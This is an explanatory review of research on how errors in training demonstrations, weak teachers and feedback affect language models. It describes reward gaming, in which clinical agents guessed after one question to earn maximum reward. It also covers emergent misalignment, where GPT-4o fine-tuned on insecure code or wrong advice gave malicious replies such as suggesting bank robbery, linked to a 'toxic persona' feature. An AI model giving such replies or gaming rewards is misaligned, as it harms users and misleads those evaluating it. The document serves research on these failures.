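In free-form mathematics, accuracy can fall steadily, starting at low error rates. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model write solutions to competition problems, then asked it for thoroughly flawed ones with invented formulas and false lemmas. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of both. Its best accuracy during training was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at one half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Before fine-tuning, it solved 12% of problems without examples in the prompt. Misra and colleagues trained models on corrupted GSM8K solutions before applying reinforcement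 learning. Accuracy after SFT also fell as the share of corrupted solutions rose, for all six types of error they tried.

Solutions that a model gets wrong by accident do less harm than deliberately bad ones. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% when Chandra and colleagues trained it on solutions from the larger model that accidentally ended in a wrong answer, compared with 17% when they trained it on correct solutions written by people. The researchers inspected ten of the larger model's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten solutions with correct final answers were fundamentally flawed.

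Human solutions may also be less effective for training because their style is hard for the model to predict. Rewording them with a language model, without correcting anything, raised accuracy from 17% to 20%. An experiment that compares human demonstrations with synthetic ones can therefore confuse the effects of errors and style. When the same model wrote all the solutions, correctness made a large difference on at least one task. In a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. The model could barely play this game before training, so it had to learn more from the demonstrations.

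### When wrong answers on one subject change behaviour on others

The tests so far have measured accuracy on tasks similar to those in the training data or on other exam-style questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a wider effect. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

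In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same effect with ordinary bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After training on wrong answers in any one field, the model gave misaligned replies to some of 44 unrelated or loosely related test questions. The researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

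The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure.

The model's internal activity changed at a lower share of wrong answers than its replies did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned replies in their test. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

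They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can strengthen a malicious character, because strengthening it makes those answers more probable, which lowers the log loss. The character's other habits then appear as well.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, by Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), is less clear about whether low error rates do serious harm. (Jian Ouyang is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper.) They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four fields, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct, and had a language model grade the results. In the abstract, they write that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically lowers performance in the field but not moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect on both insignificant. In the conclusion, they describe a dramatic drop in both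 when only 10% of the data is incorrect.

Their measurements mostly agree with the results section. The table, calculated from the counts in their appendix, shows the share of answers graded poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong answers.

| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
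| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

Ouyang and colleagues used greedy decoding. As the theory of scattered errors suggests, the models had a lower error rate than their demonstrations in nearly every case, and a much lower one when at most half of the demonstrations were wrong. GPT-4o could answer almost all of these questions before fine-tuning, which probably helped too.

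Even at low error rates, fewer answers received the top grade, "excellent". With 10% wrong demonstrations, the number fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But the researchers did not fine-tune any model on entirely correct data, so the drop could come from imitating shorter or plainer answers rather than from the errors.

Harmful replies outside the trained field appeared only at high error rates. Models trained on obviously wrong financial advice gave no harmful replies to unrelated questions when up to 50% of the training answers were wrong, but the share of harmful replies rose to 9.5% at 75% wrong answers and 22.5% at 90%. With subtly wrong advice, it was 5.0% at 75% and 38.9% at 90%. Models trained on faulty code gave no harmful replies at any level. The health figures are unusable because the table for that field repeats the finance results.

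Wang and colleagues saw misalignment from health advice at a much lower error rate of 25%. Differences in the data, graders or decoding may explain this. For example, a model that gives a harmful reply in 3% of samples will usually give none under greedy decoding.

### Why label-noise theory does not predict this

Classical guarantees cover new inputs from the same source as the training data. If a developer trains a model only on health questions, the guarantees limit its error on new health questions but not on questions about making money. A rule that gives bad advice only about health can answer every health question the same way as a rule that gives bad advice about everything. Both rules then have the same log loss on health demonstrations, and no number of them can distinguish the rules. Which rule the model learns depends on what pretraining has made easy.

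In noise models, a wrong label is evidence only about the rule for answering such inputs. A language model, however, has learned from pretraining that the quality of a text is also evidence about its writer. For example, someone who recommends ignoring chest pain is more likely than other writers to give dangerous advice about money. A wrong answer can therefore raise the probability the model assigns to a careless or malicious writer, even when most answers are correct.

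A simple calculation shows why one half is no longer the relevant limit. Suppose a model can represent the writer of a set of answers as either a careful adviser who errs 5% of the time or a careless one who errs 50% of the time. Each wrong answer is ten times as likely to come from the careless adviser, while each right answer is only 1.9 times as likely to come from the careful one. Over a large dataset, the careless adviser becomes the better explanation once about 22% of the answers are wrong. The threshold depends on the kinds of writer the model can represent, which may be why it differs between health advice and code.

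This account also fits the way the damage reverses. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 correct examples. Secure code reduced misaligned replies to 0.1%, and correct health advice to 0.5%. Health advice can correct a model trained on faulty code if both datasets change which kind of writer the model imitates, but not if each label is evidence only about its own rule. The repair was incomplete, since the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

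Honest human mistakes may be much less likely to have this effect. The wrong answers in these experiments came from a model that the researchers had asked for bad advice, and many of those answers were reckless. A contractor who writes 860,000 instead of 866,000 shows little sign of malice, because careful people make such slips too. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

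## How can a model outperform the demonstrations it learned from?

A model can outperform its demonstrations if their errors are harder for it to fit than the right answers. Errors that differ from one demonstrator to the next tend to cancel out. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out, but a pretrained model may still not learn them if the pattern doesn't match how the model groups similar inputs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a small language model as the fallible demonstrator. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a stronger model trained on the small model's answers becomes more accurate than the small model.

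### How much of the gap a student can recover

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels. To find out what the student was capable of, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

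PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

In one test, the teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the copy trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and that copy, or 42%.

In the main tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 yes-or-no text tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt also measured gains over unreliable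 demonstrations.

PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are, because a strong student may beat its teacher before training on the teacher's labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested a 13-billion-parameter student on multiple-choice questions. The teacher scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels, and 81.2% when trained on correct labels instead. Its PGR is 83%, but it would have been 81% without training. The teacher's labels produced only 12% of the improvement from correct labels. Across eight pairs of models, that share ranged from 12% to 91%.

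Better label selection closed most of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was correct, then kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. The 13-billion-parameter student then reached 80.9%. Training the network required correct labels, but these could come from a different set of questions.

Recent gains from new training methods may be fragile. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared how well people and AI agents could improve the same student model. Two researchers using methods from earlier studies reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results did not carry over to production.

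### What averaging can and cannot explain

Averaging removes independent errors, as the theory of random noise predicts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models nearly always played their most probable move, those trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers link this to a lack of diversity in its data.

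Averaging doesn't remove a shared misconception if everyone contributes equally. But Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can outperform all its sources if people write more about what they know. Suppose nine contractors make the same mistake when reading tables with figures in thousands, and an accountant reads them correctly. If each of the ten answers the same number of table prompts, 90% of the answers are wrong. If the accountant answers 20 and the others answer two each, 20 of the 38 answers are right, a narrow majority. A developer could encourage this pattern by letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise.

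A student can outperform a single teacher model that labels every input consistently, but it can correct a wrong label only by using what it learned from other inputs. Averaging several answers to the same input doesn't help, because the teacher gives the same label each time. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) note in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the errors of such a teacher don't fit the usual noise models. For any given input, the error rate η(x) is either 0 or 1.

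### Why correct answers can be easier to fit

With unlimited data, a flexible student that minimised its loss would copy its teacher perfectly and do no better. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments did copy some errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model can already do many of the tasks, so the weak labels only have to bring out that ability.

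*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three possible explanations besides pretraining, all from earlier theory: greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and stopping before the student learns the teacher's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PGR on the text tasks would have been 15 percentage points higher if they had used correct labels to choose when to stop training.

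Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how a student can filter errors in a simplified setting, with a linear student trained to minimise squared error. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that its features can represent and drops the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 when the largest errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 when they don't. A student can do worse than its teacher because it may also be unable to represent part of the truth.

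Lang and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate the role of the student's features. Their teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and leaves ties unlabeled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then repeats all the rule's mistakes. Another student might use features from a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together. To copy the rule's mistakes, this student would have to separate a glowing review that mentions a "horrible" villain from other glowing reviews, which is hard to do with those features.

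### How neighbours override a wrong label

The theorem of Lang and colleagues makes this idea precise. Take all the labelled inputs that have the same correct label, and let α be the share that the teacher mislabels, which must be below one half. The theorem then uses three definitions:

- The **neighbourhood** of an input is a set of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a review.
- The student is **robust** at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same label as the input itself.
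- **Expansion** with constant c means that correctly labelled inputs have enough mislabelled neighbours. For any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is right and robust, the neighbours must include more than c times as large a share of the mislabelled inputs.

Suppose c is 0.8 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled inputs. The neighbours of that 90% then include more than 72% of the mislabelled inputs. Because the student gives neighbours the same label, it must also label those mislabelled inputs correctly.

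If the student also fits the labels reasonably well, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × share of inputs where the student is not robust

Disagreement is how often the student contradicts the teacher's labels. Without expansion, c is zero and the bound is no better than disagreement plus α, which holds for any student. With enough expansion, the bound can fall below α, which guarantees that the student beats its teacher. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for students that give the same label to most neighbours rather than all of them.

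Suppose 100 inputs have the same correct label, and the teacher mislabels ten of them. The student treats them as ten groups of ten near-identical inputs and gives each group the single label that fits best.

| Where the wrong labels fall | Expansion c | Disagreement | Bound on the student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each group | just under 1 | 10% | about 5% | 0% |
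| All ten in one group | 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

When each group contains one wrong label, the nine correct labels around it outweigh it. If the wrong labels instead fill whole groups, they have no correctly labelled neighbours, so the student can fit every label in the data and keeps every error. If six labels in a group are wrong, the student will make things worse by extending the mistake to the other four inputs.

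Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on pretrained features, and the neighbours were paraphrases written by language models. The table shows the highest student error in five training runs.

| Reviews | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

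The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled. The result comes from a single dataset with a very crude teacher, and the researchers could only estimate expansion because calculating it exactly would take too much computation.

### Which examples make correction possible

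Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask which training examples a student needs. They assume that some examples contain an easy pattern that both the weak teacher and the student can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both patterns. In a film review, the word "horrible" might be an easy pattern, and mocking the film with faint praise might be a hard one.

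The teacher labels a review correctly if it contains the easy clue. If the review also contains faint praise, the student can learn from the correct label what faint praise means. The student can then classify reviews that contain only faint praise, which the teacher often gets wrong. Only reviews with both clues teach the student about faint praise, and these may be a small part of the dataset.

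Shin and colleagues call the share of such examples the overlap density. In their simulation, a student with very few of them could struggle even with the easy pattern. Its accuracy rose steeply as overlap density increased, and eventually approached that of a model trained on correct labels. In experiments with real data, weak-to-strong generalization also tracked their estimates of overlap density. This suggests that adding prompts on which contractors are reliable may help with harder ones, provided the two kinds share something the model can recognise.

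### When errors fill a region

Expansion applies the idea of a majority to groups of inputs that the student represents alike, rather than to single inputs. If right labels outnumber wrong ones in each group, the student can correct a teacher's errors even when they depend entirely on the input, a case that the bounded-noise assumption excludes. The student cannot correct errors that fill a whole group. For example, if contractors misread nearly every table with figures in thousands, and the model represents those tables as a distinct kind of prompt, it has few correctly labelled examples in that group to learn from.

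Burns and colleagues compared these situations at equal error rates. They trained a simple classifier, the student, on a language model's internal features, using labels from a teacher that used only some of the same features. The student could easily imitate this teacher, so it barely improved on the teacher's accuracy. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the imitable teacher's labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

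In a more extreme test, they ended each prompt with a sentence stating the teacher's label, so the student could copy it without solving the task. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it reached only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

Recent experiments confirm that student models copy systematic errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small particle-physics classifiers to match larger ones. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, the student made more of its teacher's mistakes than the same model trained without a teacher. Learning from the teacher still removed many more mistakes than it added. In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), students reproduced about 98% of the labels they received, whether 91% or 54% of those labels were right.

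Whether a student copies its teacher's errors can also depend on the training objective. The teachers in *ErrOPD* (2026) often cut lists short after the seventh item, one of them in 78% of its answers. Students trained for 42 steps with reverse KL divergence, which compares the two models on answers the student is likely to give, never made this error in 800 samples per run. SFT does not have this protection, because its log loss minimises the divergence in the other direction.

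A mismatch between datasets can also remove the student's advantage. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied teachers that rely on a clue that works for most inputs but misleads on a minority. In their theory, a student with enough labels from the teacher always improved on the teacher if the minority was equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labelled. As the minority's shares of the two datasets moved apart, the gain shrank and could disappear.

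The developer cannot tell from the teacher's labels alone whether the student outperforms the teacher. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs, teachers and students. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one case and 1 higher in the other. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels, though the number needn't grow with the size of the student's representation.

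Results from small teacher models may overstate how well models can outperform flawed human demonstrations. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas language models learn in pretraining to predict what people write. A model may therefore fit a popular misconception as easily as the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a related risk for methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels, which can pick up what people believe instead of what is true. Pretraining probably protects a model well against a miscopied figure, which resembles nothing it has learned, but much less against a medical myth it has read thousands of times.

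## When does reliable feedback undo errors learned from demonstrations?

Reliable feedback on a model's own answers can remove a mistake that most demonstrators share, as long as the model still sometimes gives the right answer. Feedback can mark an answer as wrong, which a demonstration never does. It also applies to text the model itself produces, including what it writes after making a mistake.

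### What a single judgement can settle

In the earlier example of tables headed "in thousands", 80% of contractors answer 870 and 20% answer 870,000. More demonstrations can't show whether the majority overlooked the heading or the minority applied it by mistake. But if someone who has checked the source marks 870 as wrong for even a single table, that rules out the second explanation, provided the same explanation holds for all the tables.

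Training doesn't weigh explanations like this, so in practice undoing an error takes many judgements. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and a checker scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight answers are the correct 870,000 and the rest are wrong, the average is 0.25, so those two gain probability and the other six lose it.

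Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the usual objective of such training as

average reward / c − KL divergence from the starting model

A larger c keeps the model closer to its starting point. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the model that maximises this objective satisfies

odds of a right answer = starting odds × e^(1/c)

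With c = 0.2, the odds rise 148-fold. A model that starts with a 20% chance of answering 870,000 would end with a 97% chance. It no longer matters that most contractors wrote 870, because the reward doesn't depend on how common an answer is. But if the model starts with no chance of answering 870,000, its chance stays at zero.

### Repairing corrupted arithmetic

Misra and colleagues tested this kind of repair on OLMo-2-1B. To find realistic errors, they manually sorted 601 wrong solutions from an early GRPO run. Six types covered 93.51% of them: arithmetic slips, invented numbers, wrong operations, numbers used in the wrong place, added steps and omitted steps. They then used a program to insert errors of these types into 6,913 correct GSM8K solutions.

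The researchers varied the type of error, its position (first or last equation), the share of corrupted solutions (10% to 100%), and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. This produced 360 corrupted training sets. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each of these and one on a clean set, then trained every copy with GRPO on the original problems, rewarding correct final answers. They counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two sampled answers was right.

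| Demonstrations used for SFT | Solved after SFT | Solved after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Only corrupted solutions (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight correct additions | – | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong additions | – | 69.30% |

Accuracy after SFT fell steadily as corruption rose, but average accuracy after GRPO stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the result for clean demonstrations at every level of corruption. The worst training set lowered accuracy after SFT by 43.57 points, to almost zero, but no corrupted set led to accuracy more than 1.83 points below the clean result after GRPO. Across all the sets, accuracy before GRPO was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy afterwards.

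Recovery from almost zero accuracy is plausible because the model still gets a few answers right. If it solves 0.04% of problems in two attempts, about one sampled answer in 5,000 is right. GRPO sampled eight answers in each of 40,000 steps, so even that rate would produce about 64 right answers, and the rate rises as the model learns from them. The most damaging demonstration sets also tended to combine correct working with a wrong final answer. A model trained on them may still have been able to do the arithmetic, in which case GRPO had to change only the last line.

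The last two rows of the table come from a test of how little SFT a model needs before GRPO. Each demonstration was a three-line sum in the same layout as the GSM8K solutions, and in the wrong version the numbers were random, as in 655 + 115 = 26. Eight of these wrong sums prepared the model for GRPO better than thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the model how to lay out an answer, and that the model finds the reasoning during GRPO. They suggest that long training on detailed solutions leaves the model less room to explore during GRPO. The errors probably didn't cause the advantage, since correct and wrong sums gave similar results at most other sample sizes.

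Without SFT, the model formatted its solutions badly, and the scoring program accepted a final answer only if it followed a particular marker. The 35.00% score may therefore partly reflect formatting. The same model solved 80.1% of problems when given 32 attempts at each, so it could solve many problems that it rarely answered correctly.

These results cover one small model and one type of task, and the checker had the correct final answer to every training problem, which the corrupted demonstrations lacked. A program generated the inserted errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO would remove a misconception that the model had also absorbed in pretraining.

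### A teacher that still makes mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues study a weaker kind of feedback that needs no answer key. A student model writes an answer, and at every step a teacher gives the token it would have written next. Developers call this on-policy distillation. The teacher is the same noisy expert as before, so each of its tokens comes from a source of corruption with probability η.

The number of noisy demonstrations needed to learn an answer grows exponentially with the answer's length. Feedback on the student's own text avoids this growth. In the earlier maze, where a guide passes 499 junctions before naming one of two doors, only one demonstration in 150 reaches the doors at 1% noise. A student that has learned the right turn at each junction reaches the doors on every attempt, and the teacher then names the right door at least 99% of the time. A teacher's mistake at one junction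 doesn't affect the next piece of advice, because the route continues from the student's choice.

Theorem 7 in their paper makes this precise. Under the domination condition with constant κ, the squared Hellinger distance between the student and the clean expert is at most of order

(1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)² × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the student's probabilities, with the teacher's noise added, are from the teacher's on text the student writes. The factor multiplying it doesn't depend on the answer's length. At 5% noise, that factor, 1/(1 − η)², is about 1.1, whereas the corresponding factor for demonstrations of 500 steps is about 150 billion. Without the domination condition, the bound becomes √(H × mismatch)/(1 − η), which grows only with the square root of the length H.

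A small mismatch is therefore enough, and the researchers' algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) finds a student that achieves it. NAIL starts with a finite list of candidate models, which must include the clean expert, and gives them equal weights. It then repeats three steps:

1. The student, which is the weighted average of the candidates, writes an answer.
2. The teacher gives its next token at each step of that answer.
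3. NAIL adds the known noise to each candidate's probabilities and shifts weight towards the candidates that best predict the teacher's tokens.

After n rounds, NAIL outputs the student from a randomly chosen round. Theorem 8 bounds that student's expected squared distance from the clean expert by a quantity of order

H/(1 − η) × √(ln|Π| / n)

The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy thus grows with H². Ignoring constants and without the domination condition, NAIL has a better guarantee than ordinary demonstrations for 500-step answers only when the noise rate exceeds about 1.7% per step. At 5%, it needs about ten million times fewer examples.

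NAIL has to know both η and how the corruption behaves, which a developer rarely does. Theorem 9 covers a variant, NAILGUN, that needs only upper limits. It assumes that the clean expert always gives the same answer to a prompt, that the noise rate is at most α, and that no single token receives more than a share ρ of the corruption. These limits must satisfy

α(1 + ρ) < 1

This condition is the earlier majority condition for labels, with ρ as the share of errors that coincide. It ensures that the right token is the teacher's most common one at every step. NAILGUN decodes greedily and multiplies a candidate's weight by a fixed factor each time the candidate correctly predicts the teacher's token. With a million candidates, α = 20% and ρ = 10%, about 1,950 rounds guarantee that the student's answers differ from the clean expert's on at most 5% of prompts, on average. The guarantee is the same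 for answers of any length.

The learner has to assume something about the noise. Suppose a teacher writes 866,000 in 90% of cases and 860,000 in the rest. The underlying expert could be perfect, with 10% noise, or could err 5.3% of the time, with 5% noise. Both would produce the same feedback, so the learner can't determine which expert to match, however many questions it asks.

The teacher can therefore be noisy, but it can't be wrong most of the time in a way the developer doesn't know about. If it misreads most tables with figures in thousands, its feedback on the student's own answers will teach the student to write 870 instead of 870,000. Theorem 8 would still apply if the developer knew exactly how often the teacher made that mistake.

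### Two experiments with noisy teachers

In their first experiment, Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running total at each step. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first visible error it wrote only random digits. About 0.3% of its demonstrations (roughly 9,000 out of 3 million) were error-free.

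SFT on those demonstrations failed to learn the task. Two versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, one trained on tokens the teacher supplied and the other on the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest, as the theory of clean demonstrations predicts.

Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, although, like NAIL, it used the teacher's feedback on the student's own text. It samples that text from the student's probabilities, whereas NAIL uses greedy decoding. Sampling leads to more mistakes, and in this task the teacher's feedback is useless after the first mistake. Feedback on a model's own outputs may therefore help little if those outputs go beyond the text on which the teacher is informative.

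The second experiment used GSM8K, with a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. Sampling at temperature 4 made the teacher noisy, turning its solutions into strings of random characters and reducing its accuracy from 59.89% to zero. SFT on these solutions and standard distillation both reduced the student's accuracy from 9.09% to zero.

According to the paper's main text, only the version of NAIL based on the teacher's probabilities still worked, but according to the appendix, both versions rose above 9.09%. Either way, a teacher that never finished a correct solution helped a student improve.

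This is possible because a high temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order. After the student writes a sensible line of arithmetic, the teacher still gives the correct next token the highest probability, even if it would soon make a mistake when generating on its own. The experiment therefore tests scattered noise, not shared misconceptions. It also usefully departs from the theory, because the researchers trained the student by gradient descent to match the teacher without correcting for the noise, and relied on greedy decoding to remove it.

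### When right answers are too rare to find

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because all the scores are equal. If a model answers correctly 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight answers contain at least one right answer. At 1% accuracy, about 8% of groups do, and at 0.1%, less than 1% do.

Clay and colleagues measured what happens as the starting probability falls. They rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. Before rewarding other copies in the same way, they fine-tuned them to make the quotation as improbable as possible.

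| Model | Chance of the quotation before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four after suppression | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The pattern was similar for one competition mathematics problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved it in 3.92% of attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with right-or-wrong rewards. When a judge also gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the model reached 92.2%. After suppression, it never gave the right answer under either reward, although it learned to earn much of the partial credit.

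Suppression is harsher than SFT on flawed demonstrations because it trains the model directly against the right answer. But SFT can also make the right answer very improbable if nearly every demonstration for some kind of prompt contains the same mistake and the model fits them closely. The 20% of contractors who read the tables correctly are too few to make the right answer the most likely output after SFT, but their demonstrations keep it probable enough for a second stage of training to recover it.

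Misra and colleagues' models may have recovered from very low accuracy partly because they trained on thousands of related problems. Success on the easier ones can make success on the others more likely. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this idea directly by asking a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten points each. At first, the model never succeeded.

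Four reinforcement-learning methods failed, including some designed to reward useful intermediate steps. Two of these score a step by whether it makes later success more likely, so they provided no signal when no attempt succeeded. Having a stronger model complete the attempts produced a signal, but training still failed.

Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five points solved the problem without changing the algorithm. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Graphs with branches of only two points didn't help either, because the model could solve them by simple lookup. A developer who wants to repair a rare error may therefore need easier prompts that require the same skill.

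All-wrong groups are common. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, where about 70% of steps produced no learning signal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with only wrong answers and a model's relative test performance.

Too much SFT can make reinforcement learning's search harder even when the demonstrations are correct. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate software screens, reinforcement learning reached the highest reward when it started after one pass of SFT, compared with up to five. *PriFT* (2026) compares ways of weighting the SFT loss. One of them produced a better model than standard SFT, but reinforcement learning then improved it less, particularly when measured by success in any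 of 16 attempts. This is probably because the weighting concentrated probability on fewer lines of reasoning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning restores some of the ability on unfamiliar tasks that SFT removes, but only when it starts from a certain range of SFT checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always correct an error, even when the model can sample the right answer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model to question simulated patients and then choose an action. When the SFT data omitted the right behaviour for rare high-risk cases, reinforcement learning didn't reliably restore it, though the model could still produce it. Rare prompts contribute little to the average reward, so training can raise the average without correcting the errors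 on those prompts. A developer may have to find the affected prompts and include more of them during reinforcement learning.

### When there is no reliable check

Feedback corrects only the errors it measures. In Murphy and Saenz's experiments, an agent could earn the maximum final-outcome reward by guessing. Models trained on that reward often raised their average reward while asking only one question before acting. In one of three simulated tasks, adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved results across three training runs. The effect on dangerous cases is much less certain, because the test set for that task contained only two high-risk patients.

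Even with an exact answer key, grading depends on software that can find the answer in a model's output. Verma describes an evaluation that cut off a model's solutions before they reached the final answer, then took an intermediate number as the result. A program that compares answers as text may also reject 1/2 when the key lists 0.5. If the reward uses such a program, training will penalise correct work. Misra and colleagues' strict marker also gave no credit for a correct number in the wrong format.

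Many instructions have no answer key, so developers have a person or a model score the responses. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO can then reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a judge gives four wrong answers scores of −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.3. The average is −0.7, so GRPO makes the last answer more probable even though it is wrong. This can't happen when every wrong answer scores 0 and every right answer scores 1, because a wrong answer then never scores above the average.

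If the scores contain no information, a second training stage can make the model much worse at tasks it could already do. Clay and colleagues assigned random rewards to an OLMo 3 model's answers to 100 mathematics prompts, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%.

An imperfect substitute for an exact check can still be useful. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses signals from inside a language model to reward it for avoiding or correcting false statements in open-ended answers. In one test, SFT on examples of corrections and retractions reduced false statements less than a third as much as reinforcement learning did. The comparison is preliminary because the researchers tested the SFT model on only one random seed and did not fully evaluate it.

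## What happens when the feedback is unreliable too?

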